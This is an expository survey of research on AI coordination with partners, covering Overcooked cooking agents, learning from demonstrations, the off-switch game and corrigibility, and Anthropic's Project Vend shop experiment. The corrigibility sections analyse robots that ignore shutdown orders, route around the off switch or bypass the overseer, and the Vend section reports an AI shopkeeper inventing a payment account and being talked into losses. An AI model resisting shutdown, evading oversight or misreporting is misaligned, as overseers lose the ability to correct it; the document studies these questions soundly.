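One can work out what such an agent comes to believe. If both players always choose B in the partly random game, the payoffs of 14 pull the estimate up by α(14 − Q) and the payoffs of 0 pull it down by βQ. With small learning rates, the estimate settles around the point where these are equal, which is Q = 14α/(α + β). The same reasoning gives the row player's estimates of A and C while the column player is still choosing at random:

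| β as a share of α | Both play B, for 14 or 0 | A, with a random teammate | C, with a random teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 12.7 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 10.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 7 | −6.3 | 1.7 |

No ratio of β to α both keeps A ahead of C while the teammate experiments and leads the players to value the gamble, B, at less than 11. When β is a tenth of α, A stays ahead of C, but if the two players get into the habit of choosing B, they will value it at 12.7 and see no reason to try for 11. When β is three tenths of α, they value B at less than 11, but C looks better than A in the early rounds, so they move towards C as averaging players do.

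Lenient learners get round this by changing the ratio over time. The agent keeps a "temperature" T for each action in each state and ignores a bad result with probability

1 − exp(−K · T),

where K is a constant. Every time the agent takes the action, T falls by a fixed proportion. If K is 2, and T starts at 1 and falls by a tenth each time, the agent ignores 86 per cent of bad results at first, 50 per cent after ten tries and 1 per cent after fifty. It forgives its teammate while both are inexperienced, and by the time it has tried an action often, it is taking an average. In the partly random game, its estimate for B should eventually fall to 7.

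In *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to neural networks that had to learn to carry an object together. When rewards were random, lenient learners were more likely than hysteretic ones to find the best joint policy. But temperatures tended to cool too early in the hard parts of the task, before the agents had learned what those parts were worth, so the researchers had to design a special cooling schedule.

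Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019) built the climbing game into a larger game about two firefighters, each of whom makes one irrevocable choice that decides how the episode ends. Hysteretic and lenient learners did fairly well when the firefighters could watch each other choose. When they could not, both kinds of learner settled on inferior joint policies. The lenient learners either stayed forgiving for too long and were misled by the random payoff, or started averaging too early and gave up on the best action.

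Their own method tries to identify which bad results are the teammate's fault. It estimates the range of total rewards that each choice brings when the two players coordinate, and discards episodes whose totals fall outside that range. In the climbing game, the aim would be to discard the −30s and keep both the 14s and the 0s. The method consistently found the best joint policy, with and without random rewards.

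### A perfect opponent and a perfect partner

The learners in the climbing game train with the partner they will have to work with, but in self-play an agent trains with copies of itself and may then have to play with strangers. Programs trained this way, or with a group of similar programs, have performed impressively against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that this is because those games are competitive, and they use two small game trees to explain their reasoning.

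In both trees, the program chooses left or right, and then the human does. In the first, the human tries to keep the program's score low. The program expects perfect play and chooses right, where a perfect opponent would limit its score to 3. The human makes a mistake, and the program gets 7.

In the second tree, the human and the program share the score. The program again expects perfect play and goes left, where a perfect partner would bring them 8. The human makes a mistake, and they get 1, the lowest score in the tree.

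Both programs assume that the human will play perfectly. A perfect opponent is the worst case, so the first program will get at least 3 against anyone. But a perfect partner is the best case, so the second program, like the dinner host who cooks nothing, depends on others doing their part and can get at most 8.

### Cooking with a stranger

To measure the effect, Carroll and colleagues wrote a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. The researchers designed most of the five kitchens to be difficult in a particular way:

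| Kitchen | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily bump into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some of the jobs |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks have to get round a loop without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can deliver a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them round it |

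Three of the agents used no human data. The first trained in self-play. The second came from a population of three agents that trained with each other, with altered copies of the best one replacing the worst. The third was a planner that worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took its own first action, saw what its partner did and planned again. This is FF-Replan with a partner's actions in place of chance outcomes, and each new plan relies on the partner as much as the last one did.

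The other agents used data from people. For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people, divided them into two sets, and trained a network on each set to imitate the players. A reinforcement-learning agent trained with one network as its partner, and a second planner used the same network to predict its partner's moves. The researchers also tested that network as a cook. The other network, the "human proxy", stood in for a person in the tests.

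In most kitchens, agents that trained from the start with a competent model imitating a person let it do the cooking and never learned to cook well themselves. The researchers therefore began with self-play and brought in the human model gradually. This was unnecessary in Forced Coordination, where an agent that leaves the work to its partner gets no reward.

The paper gives the simulated scores only as charts, but the differences are large. The self-play and population agents scored very well with their own copies but far worse with the human proxy, where they struggled to match even the network that only imitated people. The agent trained with a human model did much better with the proxy. The proxy's weaknesses cannot explain all of the drop in the self-play agents' scores, because an agent trained directly with the proxy scored far higher with it than they did. In one of the two positions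 in Asymmetric Advantages, however, self-play agents scored higher with the proxy than with their own copies, perhaps because the proxy's role there is hard to learn.

The agents' behaviour suggests that they expected their partners to follow the patterns they had learned in self-play. In Asymmetric Advantages, they had learned to use only the top pot, and they stood waiting for their partner to deliver the soup from it while the partner was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they expected everyone to go round the loop in the direction they were used to, and kept colliding with their partner until the partner gave way.

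### A slightly wrong model of the partner

The joint planner needed so much computation that the researchers could test it in only two of the kitchens. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored even higher than the self-play agents did with copies of themselves. Its score fell sharply with the human proxy, largely because it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible and the proxy was much slower.

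Giving the planner an exact copy of the proxy as its forecast fixed this, but giving it the other imitation network, trained on different games by the same group of people, did not. With that network, the planner and the proxy often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. The researchers had made both of them deterministic to save computation, so if neither the kitchen nor the cooks' positions changed, the planner repeated its wrong forecast and kept waiting for an action the proxy never took.

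A reinforcement-learning agent used the same imperfect model without any such collapse. It had trained with a version of the model that varied its actions, so it had some practice with a partner that acts unexpectedly. The planner treated the model's predictions of its partner's actions as certain and had no way to learn when they were wrong.

### Real people adapt

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played in all five kitchens with one of three agents: the self-play agent, the population agent or the agent trained with a human model. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. In some cases, it and its human partner also did significantly better than two people playing together.

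The agent trained with a human model had a smaller advantage than in simulation, and that advantage depended somewhat on which games the researchers counted. They removed 41 games, in many of which people had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would happen. In the remaining games, it did significantly better than both of the other agents. With the uncooperative games included, its lead over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

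The difference is probably smaller in part because people learn to work around a partner that doesn't adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup to the serving area by the same route, even when somebody was standing in it. People noticed and got out of the way, which the proxy never did. The agent assumed its partner would adapt to it, and people made that partly true by doing all the adapting themselves.

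### Unfamiliar kitchens or clashing habits?

Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that these failures came from training on too narrow a range of situations. An agent that trains only with itself may never see plates left in odd places, for example, and so may fail with a stranger who leaves them there. One reason for doubt was that population training should make agents more robust, yet agents trained that way had the same problem. Another was that a planner can handle any situation, yet it also did badly. Carroll and colleagues did allow that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

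Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested this. They trained ten self-play agents separately for each kitchen and paired them with one another, an arrangement known as cross-play. They then trained ten more, but started each training game from a situation that had come up when separately trained agents played together. Each agent still trained only with its own copy, so no two of them could develop shared habits. These are the average scores:

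| Kitchen | Ordinary training: own copy | Ordinary training: strangers | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts more than doubled the scores with strangers in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents do worse with strangers than with copies of themselves mostly because they face unfamiliar situations, so Overcooked is a poor test of whether agents can coordinate with new partners.

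The paper's figures strongly support this for Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappears. Summed over all five kitchens, the gap falls by a little over half. In Coordination Ring, it is still 71 points, partly because the agents also became much better at playing with their own copies. Two cooks in that kitchen can also get in each other's way even when each has a good plan.

The unfamiliar partners in this experiment were other programs, and people may differ even more from the partners an agent trained with. In Cramped Room, ordinary self-play agents had no trouble playing with one another. But when Gessler and colleagues themselves played with the agents from the 2019 study and left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down again. This observation is informal, but it fits their explanation.

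They also describe a game that separates the two explanations completely. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light either of two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the animal. He can always get it right by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses. Yet agents trained in self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the few bulbs his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

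No amount of varied experience would help Bob if Alice had to invent a code. If she could only raise her left or right hand, "left means cat" and "left means dog" would work equally well. Bob would have to guess which code a new Alice was using, even if he had seen both hands raised many times.

A further experiment in Overcooked could show which problem caused a given failure. When two agents that are new to each other get stuck, the experimenter would replace one with a copy of the other and continue the game from that point. If the two copies are also stuck, the agent can't handle the situation. If they go back to making soup, the original partners' habits must have clashed.

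Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens where habits matter more. In some, only one cook can see which recipe to make and has to let the other know. Self-play agents invented private signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. In the simplest of these kitchens, they averaged 154 points with their own copies and −55 with strangers, who often kept delivering the wrong dish. Varied starts raised the score with strangers only to −17, but raised it from 36 to 112 in a kitchen where the informed cook can demonstrate the recipe by starting to cook it. The meaning of that action is obvious, so an agent can learn it without agreeing on a code.

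### Training with many partners, including bad ones

An agent that has only worked with itself may expect too much of its partners, and an obvious remedy is to train it with a variety of them. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, by Strouse, McKee and colleagues, introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which does this in two stages. The researchers first trained 32 agents separately in self-play and saved three versions of each: the untrained agent, the agent at half its final score, and the fully trained agent. They then trained a new agent with all 96 versions as partners.

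The 32 separate training runs produce partners with different habits, and the three versions differ in skill. The partners no longer learn at this stage, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The unskilled partners turned out to matter a great deal. This table gives the average number of deliveries per game, over all five kitchens:

| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished versions only |
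|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Various self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent that had met only experts, thirty-two in all and each with its own habits, made almost no deliveries with an untrained partner, although in most of the kitchens it could have cooked and served the soup by itself. This result fits the argument about unfamiliar states, because clumsy partners also create unusual situations. But it doesn't rule out a separate benefit from learning that a partner may not do its share.

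Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Teams that included the Fictitious Co-Play agent had the highest average score (p < 0.001), and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a model of human play. In kitchens with two pots, it used its most-used pot only 55.5 per cent of the time, much as people do, while all the other agents strongly favoured one pot. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to get "stuck" until the participant moved out of their way.

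The method can prepare an agent only for the kinds of partner in its population, and Strouse and colleagues expect that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population. Gessler and colleagues tried the method with a fairly small population in the simple kitchen with the hidden recipe. It scored 46 points in cross-play, the best of the four methods they tested there. With its own copy it scored only 64, compared with 154 for self-play, because an agent that must be ready for any partner cannot rely on a private code, even with a partner who knows it.

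### Human studies from 2026

In 2026, three research groups published new methods that change what an agent learns to expect of a partner, and tested them with people.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates varied partners by penalising them for going near randomly chosen situations. For example, a partner that must avoid one corner of the kitchen finds another way to make soup. The main agent trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself. As training goes on, the method less often blocks essential situations, such as picking up a plate, because the agent learns little from a partner that never picks up plates.

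In simulation, this raised the average score with strangers in Counter Circuit to 168, compared with 107 for Fictitious Co-Play and 32 for self-play. The agent also scored 246 with its own copy, more than the self-play agent's 158, so preparing for strangers doesn't always make an agent worse with a familiar partner. How much worse self-play agents do with strangers than with their own copies depends heavily on the details of training. In Forced Coordination, self-play agents scored about 200 with their own copies both in these experiments and in those of Gessler and colleagues, but with strangers they scored 10 and 138, respectively.

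*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) considers a partner who is often out of sight. The agent works in a burrito kitchen and sees only a small area around itself. A separate part of its network estimates where the partner is and what it will probably do next. In simulation, switching off these estimates reduced the score most with the partners that spent the most time out of view. Training the agent requires labels for the partner's true position and actions, which are easy to get from a simulator but may be hard to get elsewhere.

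In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train an agent in thousands of computer-generated kitchens with partners at three levels of skill. The agent also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. Since that depends on the partner's next move, the agent has to learn something about its partner to predict well.

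The results with people were as follows:

| Study | People | Test | Results for the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | One-minute games in all five Overcooked kitchens | Highest score in every kitchen (p < 0.001); fewest collisions per delivery and best ratings for smooth teamwork (p < 0.01) |
| Yang and colleagues | 66 | Burrito kitchen with a limited view; three agents per person | Highest score; most often ranked first; best ratings in all six survey categories |
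| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 200-step games in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit; six agents per person | Significantly higher average score than every other agent; rated more adaptable, less frustrating and less obstructive |

All three papers show the human scores only in charts, so it is easier to tell that the new agents were better than to tell by how much. Each group also chose the rivals for its own method, so their results are not enough to rank the three methods. Zhang and colleagues' test was the most demanding in one respect, because their agent had never trained in either of the two kitchens, while most of its rivals had trained in them.

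Their agent is also the clearest example of a program that does not take its partner's help for granted. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it is holding an onion and can either put it in the nearest pot, which will then need another, or take it to a different pot that needs only one more. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearest pot, which is more efficient if the partner brings the next onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to fill the other pot, so that at least one soup gets made. It estimates the partner's skill from the game so far, and its estimates for human partners loosely matched their self-reported experience with Overcooked.

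## Learners that assume a person is trying to teach them

Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, who all know that their job is to make soup, a household robot may not know what its owner wants and has to work it out from what the owner does. Its conclusion depends on why it thinks the owner acted that way. An owner who keeps to the path beside a lawn may be teaching the robot to stay off the grass, or may just be going for a walk.

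### A game in which only one player knows the goal

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches a person act and looks for the rewards that would explain the actions. It normally assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped this assumption. In their game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these as it watches the person. Sharing a reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Researchers call the wider family of such games assistance games.

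In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude only that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

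Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrations on a grid for 500 random reward functions. The robot behaved significantly better after demonstrations designed to inform it than after those of an expert who just collected as much reward as possible. But the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which a real person might not.

### The same walk, read in two ways

A literal person just does the task, while a pedagogic person acts to inform the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference with a lawn. The robot knows it can walk on the pavement but thinks the grass is equally likely to be open or forbidden. If the grass is open, a literal person is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is open. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

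Suppose the robot sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes a literal person, the probability that the grass is open falls from one half to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

If the robot assumes the person is teaching it, the probability that the grass is open falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were open. The robot is assuming a helpful world, since it relies on the person to show it anything worth knowing and treats whatever the person doesn't show as evidence.

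To put a price on the two readings, suppose the robot later has to get past the lawn by itself. Crossing the grass is worth 5 if it is open and −1 if it is forbidden, and going round is worth 0. At a probability of 1/3, crossing is worth 1 on average, so a robot that assumes a literal person crosses even after seeing the person on the pavement. A robot that assumes a pedagogic person crosses only if it has seen the person on the grass. These are their average payoffs:

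| The robot assumes | The person is pedagogic | The person is literal |
|---|---|---|
| A pedagogic person | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| A literal person | 2 | 2 |

Milli and Dragan call these the pedagogic robot and the literal robot. They prove that in any game with a shared payoff, the four pairs rank as follows, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. literal robot, pedagogic person
3. literal robot, literal person
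4. pedagogic robot, literal person

The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with the literal robot. A pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with the pedagogic robot.

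The mismatched pair with the pedagogic robot therefore never does better than the other mismatched pair. This does not settle which robot to build, because the other pair benefits from a person who is teaching. If crossing open grass were worth 3 instead of 5, the top row of the table would be 1.5 and 0.75, and the bottom row 1 and 1. Mistaking a teacher for a literal person would then lose the pair 0.5, and the opposite mistake only 0.25. A designer who expected equal numbers of both kinds of people would do better with the pedagogic robot.

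### What people do when they try to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the robots on data from 60 people who had moved through small grids of coloured tiles for an earlier study. The goal was worth 10 points, and each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, giving eight possible combinations. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn the learner's points too. These teachers were more likely than the first group to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

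Each robot watched the moves and guessed which of the eight combinations was true. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with literal people than the literal robot was with teachers. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though the difference was not significant.

The pedagogic robot used a model of teaching from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these same demonstrations. It did better than the literal robot when Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, but it had trouble with real teachers because they behaved differently.

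Some of the teachers hardly seemed to teach at all. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of them, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people in the literal group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which the other 30 per cent of teachers were literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

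Giving the robot a better model of its teachers did not help. A blend of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's moves far better than either model alone, but a robot that used the blend was no better at guessing the colours. Milli and Dragan explain why with an artificial example of two goals and nine demonstrations. Six of the demonstrations could have come from only one of the goals, so they identify it under either of two models. The other three are ambiguous, and two of those come from the second goal. One model predicts the nine demonstrations better overall but treats the ambiguous kind as equally likely under both goals. The other predicts worse but leans towards the second goal in ambiguous cases, so it is better at inferring goals. It gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 4/27, compared with 1/8 for the first model. (Milli and Dragan print 8/81 instead of 4/27,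 which would reverse the comparison, but their tables give 4/27.)

Reading demonstrations literally may be safer even when the person is teaching, because it requires less of the person. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell says that learning from ordinary demonstrations relies only on people being able to do roughly what they want. A person could tell the robot much more by using a code, such as spelling out detailed preferences in left and right moves through a maze. But if the robot used the wrong code, there would be no limit to how badly it might behave, and it might even pursue the opposite of what the person wanted.

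### A robot that nobody can correct

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defends the pedagogic reading with an example in which the literal reading leaves the person helpless. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked one block on another. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

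A literal person who wants the low shape always places the third block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. If the robot starts with a probability b that the person wants the low shape, a block at the side raises this to 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2, the probability rises only to 1/3, so the literal robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts the third block on top, the robot is certain that they want the tall shape and finishes it. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants the low shape therefore cannot get it, wherever they place the third block.

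A pedagogic robot takes a block at the side to mean the low shape and a block on top to mean the tall one. The person can send either signal without giving anything up, because both placements suit the tall shape equally well. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning is optimal in any game where every goal has its own signal and the person gives up nothing by sending it.

Their result assumes that the person signals. With b = 0.2, the literal robot builds the wrong shape 20 per cent of the time with either kind of person. The pedagogic robot never builds the wrong shape with a pedagogic person, but does so 40 per cent of the time with a literal one, who often starts the tall shape at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pedagogic robot responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control. A literal person can learn to start the tall shape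 on top, but nothing they could learn would make a literal robot build the low shape. The argument is strongest where the same person uses the robot repeatedly and can see its mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculation, not with human participants.

### The off switch

A person can also correct a robot by switching it off, if the robot allows it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure how good a particular action would be for them. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

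Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 2 = 6 on average. Now suppose the robot defers to a person who can tell which case it is, but who makes the wrong choice with probability e. The average is then

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 10 × e = 8 − 10e,

so deferring pays only if e is below 0.2. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game in a similar way, with two possible preferences and a fixed probability that the person acts rationally.

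| | Average value | Bad action goes ahead | Person blocks a good action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts at once | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Robot defers, e = 0 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Robot defers, e = 0.05 | 7.5 | 1% | 4% |
| Robot defers, e = 0.2 | 6 | 4% | 16% |
| Robot defers, e = 0.4 | 4 | 8% | 32% |

This robot defers to the person, leaving the switch alone, because it trusts them to use it when the action is bad. It would have no such reason to accept being struck by lightning. Like any helpful-world assumption, this trust can be mistaken. A robot that believes the person's error rate e is 0.05 when it is really 0.4 expects a payoff of 7.5 and gets 4, which is less than it would get by ignoring the person.

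Trusting the overseer too little also lowers the robot's payoff. If e is 0.05 but the robot believes it is 0.3, the robot acts at once and gets an average of 6 instead of 7.5. It also carries out the bad action in 20 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent. Even the overseer who errs 40 per cent of the time stops most bad actions, and lowers the average payoff only by stopping so many good ones. Someone who cares mainly about preventing harm might therefore want the robot to defer even when deferring lowers the average payoff.

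Whether the robot should defer also depends on its confidence. If the action is good with probability p, deferring is best only when the person's error rate e is below both p and 1 − p, which means the person must make fewer mistakes than the robot would by following its own best guess. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time, so as it learns more about what the person wants, the person must be more reliable for it to keep deferring.

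Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. They also consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

σ² × (average responsiveness of the person) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot).

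Responsiveness is how quickly the person's chance of approving an action rises with the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. When a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool, the first term is small because the car knows what to do and can learn little from the toddler's choices, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

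A less certain robot has a stronger incentive to wait, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful. In simulations, this loss in usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the robot is wrong about what the person could want

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the robot's uncertainty protects the person only if the robot considers the right possibilities. In Carey's example, a safe plan is worth 1, and a risky plan is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, which are equally likely. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns a minus sign into a plus, so it believes the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54.

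This robot is still uncertain about θ and can learn from the person. But if the person's protests convince it that θ = 1, the risky plan only looks better to it. It ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no payoff in the game exceeds 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

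If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can raise the average to 0.9 by asking for the safe plan and switching off any robot that disobeys. This fails if the faulty robot can go around the place where the button takes effect. Carey therefore wants the robot to have a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove or avoid.

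Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, include a reply to Carey that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that to their knowledge the original researchers never claimed their method would survive such errors. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it is less reassuring about the robot, because people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong.

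Freedman and Gleave find further problems that arise even without a programming error. If the game lasts 100 rounds, a robot that receives a shutdown order after proposing one action may prefer to skip a turn and propose another. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut off" fixes this. Asking also takes the person's time, and in the worked example with e = 0.05, the robot would stop asking if the penalty for each question exceeded 1.5. But Freedman and Gleave note that their disobedient robots typically pause or become cautious and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected, whereas Carey's faulty robot goes ahead with it.

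A robot can make Carey's kind of mistake without any bug if its designers leave out something the person cares about. Hadfield-Menell describes to Filan a repeated version of the game in which a person recommends one of ten actions. Including irrelevant features did little harm, because the robot eventually ruled them out. When relevant features were missing, the robot could become confidently wrong, and it sometimes disobeyed in the first round. Hadfield-Menell therefore favours simple obedience, at least for a long initial period, unless the designers are confident they have identified what matters.

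Another remedy is for the robot to check whether any of the goals it is considering explains the person's behaviour. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this to people who push a robot to correct it, and has the robot learn less from a push that none of the goals explains. Carey gives a case that a check on predictions would miss. A robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one, and records both as the same action, can predict the person perfectly and still always choose the bad one.

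### Overseers who know less, and robots that defer anyway

Even a perfectly rational overseer may lack information. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The payoffs from running the code are:

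| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| **Older system** | 3 | −5 |
| **Newer system** | −1 | 5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve only on the newer system, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant bypasses the person because asking about older code would lose the payoff of 3 without preventing any loss. The person would block the older code on the older system, where it works, and approve it on the newer one, where it doesn't. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

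*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a stage in which the person communicates a preference and the robot estimates its value from that message. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about the estimate. A learning method that outputs only a best guess, with no measure of uncertainty, therefore risks producing a robot that disables the switch.

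Most assistance games solved so far are tiny. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used about ten possible reward settings or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for a repeated version of the game, in which the person sees the state of the world and the assistant sees only the person's actions. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward is at least about 63 per cent of what the best joint plan would have achieved, and guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning algorithms, but the person must follow a particular one, so this guarantee also depends on an assumption about how people behave.

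Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead makes deference a goal in itself. The agent has five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference, keeping the off switch available and truthfulness ahead of its task, so its willingness to wait does not depend on how reliable it thinks the overseer is. In the worked example, such an agent would defer even to a person who errs 40 per cent of the time, and would earn 4 instead of 6.

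## Language-model agents that trust whoever they deal with

In an assistance game, the person and the robot receive the same reward, so the person has no reason to mislead the robot. A language-model agent that sends messages or places orders for its owner often deals with people who want something different from what the owner wants. For example, a customer who gets a discount gains exactly what the shop loses. An agent that tries to please customers the way it would please its owner is easy to exploit.

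### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* put the company's language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, which went by the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler. Claudius was instructed to make a profit and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

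The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. They talked it into numerous discount codes, and it let other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee's joking request for a tungsten cube had led others to ask for metal objects, and Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. It bought a large batch of cubes and then offered them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest drop in the value of the business. Anthropic shows the losses only on a chart.

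Claudius also gave Anthropic employees 25 per cent off. One of them pointed out that employees made up 99 per cent of its customers. If all customers spend similar amounts, the discount cuts revenue by almost a quarter, so the shop loses money on anything it marks up by less than about a third. Claudius called the employee's point excellent and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

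Anthropic tentatively suggests that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to grant requests immediately. That would explain the discounts, but not everything that went wrong. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. An agent that was merely too eager to please would have ordered the drinks. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

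Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Its training had probably prepared it to refuse requests that might hurt someone, but it seemed to treat requests that would only lose the shop money as ordinary favours.

### Better tools and a second manager

The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on its customers and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. The business opened branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on.

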